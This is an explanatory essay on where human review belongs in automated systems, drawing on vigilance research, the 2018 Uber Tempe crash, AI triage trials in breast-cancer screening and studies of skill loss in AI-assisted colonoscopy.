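# Where Human Checks Belong in Automated Systems: What Research Shows and What It Has Not Settled

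## What a human check is and when it is worth its cost

A human check is any point at which a person can approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. People who perform these checks include a radiologist who reads a scan after software has scored it, the safety driver in a self-driving test car, and a programmer who has to press a key before an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) can delete a file. Companies and regulators add human checks because automated systems make mistakes that a person might notice. But people are slower and more expensive than software, so having someone examine every decision removes most of the gain from automating. Companies and regulators therefore have to choose which decisions a person should look at, and when. Much of the answer depends on how many errors people notice when they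 do look, which can be considerably fewer than designers assume.

### Where a check can sit

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each action before the system takes it. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. It can stop an error before any harm occurs, but the reviewer's work grows in proportion to the number of actions, and the system has to wait whenever the reviewer is busy.

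With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. This doesn't slow the system down, but the person has to notice trouble without a prompt and early enough to intervene, which in a car may mean within a second or two.

Under deferral, the system decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person, who sees fewer cases, a larger share of which are worth reviewing. This depends on the system recognizing which cases are doubtful, because the person never sees the errors it makes with high confidence.

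A person can also review the work once it is finished, as an auditor does with a sample of payments. The reviewer can take time to examine the whole result, but can only undo actions that are still reversible, such as a bank payment, and not a letter that has already been sent. Official guidance on AI oversight therefore advises organisations to match the check to an action's risk and how easily it can be reversed.

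### The cost condition

Suppose a system takes many similar actions and a fraction p of them (the base rate of harm) are harmful. Each harmful action that goes through causes a loss of L, and each review takes c in time and wages. The reviewer stops a fraction d of the harmful actions (the catch rate) and wrongly stops a fraction f of the correct ones. Each false block causes a loss of B, in delay or lost work.

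Without the check, the expected loss per action is p·L. With it, the organisation pays c for the review, still loses p·(1−d)·L to the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and loses (1−p)·f·B to false blocks. The check pays when it lowers the total, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·B

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is its price.

If one in 10,000 of a system's actions is harmful and each harmful action causes a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $1 per action. If a review costs 50 cents and reviewers never block a correct action (f = 0), the check breaks even when reviewers catch 50% of harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 60% saves 60 cents per review on average, a net gain of 10 cents, while one who catches 10% saves only 10 cents, a net loss of 40 cents.

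Even with a good reviewer, a check can lose money if it blocks correct actions. If the reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions also stops 1% of correct ones, and each of those stoppages costs $20, false blocks cost about 20 cents per action. That turns the check's net gain of 10 cents per action into a loss of 10 cents. Because harmful actions are so rare, this reviewer stops about 100 correct actions for every harmful one that occurs.

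Checking fewer actions can therefore be worth more than checking all of them. Suppose a cheap signal picks out a tenth of the actions, including 80% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 actions, reviewing those 1,000 costs $500 and, at a catch rate of 60%, prevents an expected $4,800 of loss (again with no false blocks). Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $5,000 and prevent $6,000. The selective check lets more harm through because reviewers never see a fifth of the harmful actions, but its net gain is $4,300, compared with $1,000 for checking everything.

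The condition needs some adjustment in practice. For a review after the work is done, L should include only the part of the loss that the reviewer can still undo. Live monitoring has a cost per hour rather than per action. The condition also uses averages, so an organisation that could not survive a single loss of size L may sensibly pay for a check even when the condition is not met.

A more serious complication is that d can fall as the number of checks rises. Someone with ten times as many cases has less time for each, and if the additional cases are mostly harmless, that person also meets errors much less often. Suppose the catch rate is 60% when a person reviews the selected 1,000 actions and 10% when the same person reviews all 10,000. The first review stops 0.48 of a harmful action on average and the second stops 0.1, so ten times the work catches about a fifth as much. These catch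 rates are invented, but psychologists have been measuring the tendencies behind them since the 1940s. Programmers who supervise coding agents call one form of this decline approval fatigue.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A person can follow bad advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or fail to notice a problem because the machine did not report it, which they call an error of omission. In one cockpit experiment, researchers gave pilots false automated alerts that instructed them to shut down an engine, and every pilot did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle. Experts can therefore be sincere but wrong about how they would behave, which is a problem for anyone who designs a check by asking them. Another aviation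 study found a 55% rate of omission errors and no commission errors, so the form of the bias evidently varies with the task.

Another difficulty is that a system that rarely fails gives the person watching it almost nothing to respond to. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study this problem after suspicions arose in the field that people on watch became less effective over time. Mackworth had people watch for signals on a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, for two hours. According to the National Academies, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually. This loss is modest, but it can erase most or all of the benefit of a check with a thin margin. A fall of that size would take the 60% reviewer in the example above to between 50% and 54%, at or barely over the break-even point.

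Rarity also harms searches in which people can look for as long as they like. The best evidence from working experts comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the service's 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

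The comparison is imperfect because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. Each planted case also went to only one radiologist, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as a single reader. A study that changed only how common cancer was is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer. The gap still matters for estimating catch rates. A hospital that had tested its readers on the half-and-half batch would have recorded a catch rate of 88% for a check that caught 70% of cancers in ordinary practice.

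At still lower base rates the losses may be much larger. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Game players are not professional screeners, so the figure should not be applied directly to other work. But the base rate in the worked example, one in 10,000, is well below 0.15%, and a reviewer with a 27% catch rate would save 27 cents for every 50 cents spent. The study measured rarity by type of item, so a reviewer who regularly finds the common kinds of error may still miss most errors of an uncommon kind.

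Researchers partly understand why rarity has this effect. Signal detection theory, the usual framework for such tasks, separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a target from everything else, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became far stricter, with a standardised effect of 1.80, which is very large for psychology, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report more extreme results and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

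In the cost condition, d and f therefore tend to move together. A reviewer who rarely sees a harmful action wants more evidence before objecting, and so catches fewer harmful actions but also blocks fewer harmless ones. Managers who press reviewers to object more readily can expect them to catch some of the harmful actions they would have missed, but also to block more harmless ones.

Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after every trial whether they had been right made the shift larger, probably because, when targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets on either 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because someone who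 drifts off and answers "nothing there" will look similar in the statistics to someone who needs a lot of evidence to report a target. The cause still matters for the remedy, since shorter sessions might help a tired reader but do little for one who needs too much evidence.

No remedy for the low-prevalence effect has a strong record so far. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which examines one possible remedy, describes the effect as resistant to earlier attempts to reduce it. An organisation can at least measure its catch rate under real conditions by planting known cases in the workload, as Evans and colleagues did. None of their radiologists reported recognising a planted case, and the team suggested that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

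### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The experiments above test attention and take the reviewer's skill as given. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation also wears away that skill. Her short paper discusses chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. It is an argument based on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

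A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves people with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The two that usually remain are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. An expert who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has had no such time. Takeovers usually happen when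 something unusual is wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation does.

Monitoring is just as hard. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. That claim is stronger than a 10 percent decline supports, but the argument does not rest on it alone. An alarm can detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring also poses a logical problem. The company installed the computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, but now asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are right. A person cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time, and so can judge only whether the results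 look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge the results.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time there is to respond to a failure. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. People can handle slower failures if they keep in practice, either by taking hands-on control for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Failures should also be obvious, because an automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. The cost of a human check includes practice and training as well as wages, and the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a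 person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

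The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to then hold back hard braking for one second, to avoid a violent manoeuvre after a false alarm and to let the operator take control if the danger was real. The operator had spent most of the preceding seconds looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

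The engineers had reduced false blocks (needless emergency stops) by relying on the operator to have a high catch rate. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, so the catch was physically possible. But the operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times.

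The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that reliable machines induce. Humans, it wrote, "are very poor at this task". The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of that finding, because the operator chose to stream a show and the crash came about 19 minutes into an unbroken stretch of automated driving, within the half-hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit of sustained attention. One crash also can't show how often operators catch a system's errors. Uber's records are better evidence of a general problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, even though supervisors rarely looked at the videos from the cameras inside the cars.

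Uber had also removed most of the safeguards that might have compensated for an inattentive operator. Five months before the crash, it had begun sending cars out with one operator instead of two. The NTSB reasonably regarded the second person as a layer of safety, though one study of pilots found that a second crew member made no difference to automation bias. The loss of the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking probably mattered more. Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar and the radar in Uber's own system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Bainbridge had recommended this kind of automatic response, for failures that happen within seconds, 35 years before the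 crash.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's braking switched on, put a second operator back in the car and lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two hours, which is as long as a full session of Mackworth's Clock Test.

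## Breast cancer screening: deciding which scans need a second radiologist

In most of Europe, two radiologists examine every breast-screening scan. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so screening programmes would like to manage with fewer. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Swedish researchers tested whether software could decide which scans needed a second radiologist.

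### Double reading and the MASAI rule

Under standard double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A recall that finds no cancer is a false positive, the equivalent of a false block. It means extra tests for the clinic and needless anxiety for the woman.

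A second radiologist finds fairly few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 second readings.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) ran within the national screening programme. In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of scans should receive each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. On scans scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to switch on these marks only after examining the image themselves. The trial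 team told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the score before they started reading. They expected a high score to offset people's reluctance to report rare targets, because it meant that cancer was far more likely than usual, and they expected a low score to discourage needless recalls.

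If two radiologists read every scan, screening 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings. If only a tenth of the scans needed a second reader, the total would fall to 1,100 (900 scans read once and 100 read twice), a cut of 45%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured cut of 44%, with 61,248 readings in one group and 109,692 in another of almost equal size.

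The close match is partly a coincidence. Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, and second readings of those scans alone would have brought the total to 1,072 readings per 1,000 women. But two radiologists also read the few scans that the software failed to score, and the trial counted readings at consensus meetings, which just under 4% of scans in each group needed. The totals were about 1,155 readings per 1,000 women with AI and 2,075 without.

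Nobody timed the MASAI radiologists, but the saving in hours was probably smaller than the saving in readings, because the second readings removed were mostly of easy scans. In a German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that software had labelled normal and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones.

### What MASAI found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. They analysed 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group. Sixteen radiologists read the scans, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within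 two years.

| Outcome (95% confidence interval) | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading | Ratio (AI to standard) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Women recalled | 1.9% (1.8–2.1) | 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) | No (p = 0.08) |
| False positives | 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) | No (p = 0.92) |
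| Recalled women who had cancer | 25.5% (22.9–28.3) | 30.5% (27.8–33.3) | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) | Yes (p = 0.01) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) | No (p = 0.41) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | – | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | – | No (p = 0.88) |

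The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase, since these tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The team had decided in advance to accept the new method if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The confidence interval extends to an increase of 18%, so the method passed narrowly. The observed 12% fall could be due to chance.

On the measures used in the cost condition, the catch rate rose from about 74% to 80%, false blocks stayed level, and the number of readings fell by nearly half. These figures don't include the price of the software, and the trial's cost-effectiveness analysis was still under way when Hernström and colleagues published.

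The rise in the catch rate, or sensitivity, is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the interval rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Two random groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, then, the other 65 or so would have stayed hidden under standard reading until at least the next screening, usually a year and a half to two years later. Some were presumably dangerous cancers caught early. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would have led to needless treatment.

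The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the extra detections benefit patients. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. There was no increase in the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue). But 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were the lowest grade. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

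### How the radiologists used the scores

The rule saved work because most of the cancers were in the small share of scans with the highest score. Lång and colleagues reported results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The 2,875 scans that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, or one in every 14 scans. Scans that scored 8 or 9 contained one cancer in every 212, and the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 contained six cancers in total. The second radiologist therefore read scans that were roughly 12 times as likely to contain a detected cancer as the average scan in the group.

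Radiologists dismissed most of what the software flagged, recalling only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk, although they were told to recall a woman unless the finding was obviously false. Automatically recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have brought back more than three times as many women as the radiologists did.

Lång and colleagues took the steady false positive rate as a sign that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias. But that rate is evidence only against radiologists trusting high scores too much. Trusting low scores too much would lead them to miss cancers, and the better evidence against that is that interval cancers did not increase. Both results come from radiologists in their first 20 months with the system. Lång and colleagues warned that over-reliance could grow with time, and radiologists might also lose some of their own skill. Sánchez describes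 smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong.

### What the trial cannot separate

In MASAI, fewer scans had a second reader in the AI group than in the control group, and radiologists in the AI group were given risk scores, marks on suspicious areas and the instruction about the top 1%. Radiologists with less than two years' experience could not read alone. Because the trial compared the whole package with standard double reading, it can't show how much each part contributed.

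Removing second readers is unlikely to have raised detection, since a second reader normally finds a few more cancers. The gain probably came from the AI's scores and marks, so a clinic that used triage without showing them to its radiologists should not expect to match MASAI's results. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study that kept double reading for every scan and added AI support. Detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, which fits this explanation, but the study compared these women with earlier patients, and recalls also rose. A trial with four groups (triage only, AI information for readers only, both, and neither) would separate the effects.

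The size of the gain is also uncertain outside Malmö, where one unit read all the scans using one make of X-ray machine and one AI system. The increase in cancers found was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software, but the later cancers were few enough that chance could explain much of the change.

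### Replacing a reader or adding a safety net

ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, tested an AI system as a substitute for a radiologist. Two radiologists and the AI system each read every scan independently, and any scan that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus meeting. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found in the same women.

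Managed Healthcare Executive (2023) reported that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%), with about 4% fewer recalls. AI alone was on par with two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, although radiologists at the consensus meeting still decided whom to recall. The software replaced the people who choose which scans to discuss at that meeting. The radiologists presumably knew that a colleague was reading the same scans, so the study can't show how carefully they would read if AI were the only other reader.

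Software can also be an additional reader, but this creates work. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added Transpara to standard double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. The software found 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed, bringing the total to 115, but radiologists had to discuss 861 more scans at consensus meetings and recalled 149 more women. The team calculated that replacing one radiologist with the software would have found 111 of the cancers with 704 recalls, compared with 105 cancers and 689 recalls for two radiologists. The difference in cancers found was not statistically significant.

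Germany's PRAIM study kept both radiologists and let them choose whether to use AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software labelled 57% of scans as normal, a label radiologists could see in their work list. It also had a safety net, an alert that appeared if a radiologist judged a scan to be clear but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. It could not bias the radiologist's first look because it appeared only after they had given their own verdict.

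Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

PRAIM was not randomised, and its results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans with the AI software and switched to another program for the rest, which left a higher proportion of cancers in the control group. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a gap less than half the size of the one reported, and recalls were higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). Eisemann and colleagues corrected for which radiologists had read each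 scan and whether the software had labelled it normal, and the result held under several alternative methods. The known bias lowered the AI group's detection rate relative to the control group's, so a real gain is plausible. Its size is less certain than that of the gain in MASAI, which directly compared two randomly assigned groups.

### Why a threshold may need resetting after an update

All these arrangements rely on a cut-off score, and companies regularly update the models that produce the scores. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian scans from 2009 to 2018 with known outcomes.

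The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It also gave that score to more scans overall, 10.7% instead of 10.1%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would have added 642 second readings and sent a net 47 more of these cancers to two readers. That looks worthwhile, but a clinic that updated without checking would not have known about the change. Of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled, 31% now had a score of 10, up from 25%, so radiologists who trust the score might clear fewer such women. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 hardly changed.

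The share of scans given the lowest score, 1, changed more, from 12.2% with version 1.7 to 9.0% with version 2.1. A clinic with a special rule for those scans would have had about a quarter fewer of them after the update. Scores also vary between places. Versions with the same underlying algorithm gave 7.2% of scans a score of 10 in MASAI and 8.0% in the study by Lehnen and colleagues.

After a software update, a clinic can either keep the old cut-off and accept the additional readings or move the cut-off to keep its workload steady. The software's continuous scale allows finer adjustments than the ten whole-number scores. To choose, the clinic first has to run the new version on its own past scans. Larsen and colleagues did not test a new cut-off, so the benefit of resetting one is unknown.

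### Scans that no radiologist reads

Radiologists in MASAI found only six cancers among more than 30,000 low-scoring scans. At 50 scans an hour, the reading speed Lång and colleagues assume, finding each cancer took about 100 hours. Under full deferral, the software would clear such scans alone, and people would read only the doubtful ones. None of the trials above let AI do this, and none describes a screening programme that does so routinely. At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, and two did in PRAIM.

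Some of the evidence for going further comes from Eisemann and colleagues, who recalculated the PRAIM results as if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Leaving scans unread can only reduce the number of cancers found, so it does not explain the higher detection. It would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, while sparing about 1,900 women a recall.

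Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the University of Córdoba and colleagues have since tested the idea prospectively in Spain, screening 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, as described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Under their method, scans that the software rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The method reduced radiologists' workload by more than 60% and found over 15% more cancers, but increased recalls by around 14%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Standard double reading ran in parallel, so radiologists could still catch cancers in scans that the software had cleared.

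The cancers that software misses may also be more aggressive than average. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, four of the 115 cancers scored 7 or below, and three of those four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are very small, and newer software may do better. Of 737 cancers found by Norwegian radiologists, version 1.7 scored 32 at 7 or below, while version 2.1 scored only 10 that low.

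Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. MASAI's interval-cancer results came too late for the review, but they concern scans read by one radiologist, so they don't show what happens when no radiologist reads a scan. A trial could test this directly by randomly assigning low-risk scans to one radiologist or none and counting interval cancers. It would probably need several hundred thousand participants because so few women with low-risk scans have cancer.

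## Colonoscopy: whether doctors who rely on AI keep their skill

A human check stays useful only if the people who perform it remain able to do the work. The breast-screening trials measured how well radiologists read scans with software, but not whether they would still read as well without it. Some of the first direct evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

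### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The team compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change to let doctors get used to the system.

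The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before they began using AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, including age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors began using AI (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

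The detection rate doesn't show what share of patients with adenomas the doctors identified, because nobody knows how many had adenomas that the doctors missed. If adenomas were equally common in both groups of patients, that share fell by about a fifth. If they were less common in the second group, it fell by less, or not at all. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a substantial change.

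### Other explanations for the fall

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the difference. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the second period. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might have tired the doctors. But these figures exclude screening colonoscopies, which the doctors were presumably doing less often, so their total workload may have risen much less.

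The change in patients is harder to dismiss. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, and the centres had no recorded reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases. The second group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it.

Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, raised two further problems with the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). The study does not make clear whether all the later AI-free patients were assigned to that group at random. It also has no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Doctors who hurried through their AI-free days would look the same in the results as doctors who had lost skill.

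In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had managed without AI a few months earlier. In randomised trials, the software usually raises detection, so something else, such as a change in patients, may have lowered it in the second period, with or without AI. Another possible explanation is that doctors had become less attentive and found less even with the software on.

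The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so five doctors account for more than half of the total fall. Rates fell most at the centres where they started high. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it explains less well why they fell at all four.

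Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite gives this some support. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the software to mark an adenoma with a box may still know what one looks like. Patients are no better off if the cause is habit, but a habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

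Budzyń and Romańczyk at first told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their published reply to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and other letters, calling the study hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to find out whether the effect is real. The more cautious position fits the evidence better.

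### Later studies

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the team took it away. The researchers measured skill by the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

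The six experienced doctors scored 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the result after AI was removed is still compatible with a fall of about five points. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and scored 36.3% after losing it. Most of the apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which pushed up the group's average.

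This result does not refute the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after AI was no longer available, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Norwegian doctors could have lost a habit of waiting for the software before they were tested. The experienced ones also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors alternated between rooms with and without the software for three years. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same. However, ordinary learning over three years could hide a modest loss of skill.

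Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors at the Japanese centre had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so they were unlikely to have been overlooked. The team thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier cause. The dispute is mostly about how doctors perform while using AI, and matters less for whether they became worse at working without it.

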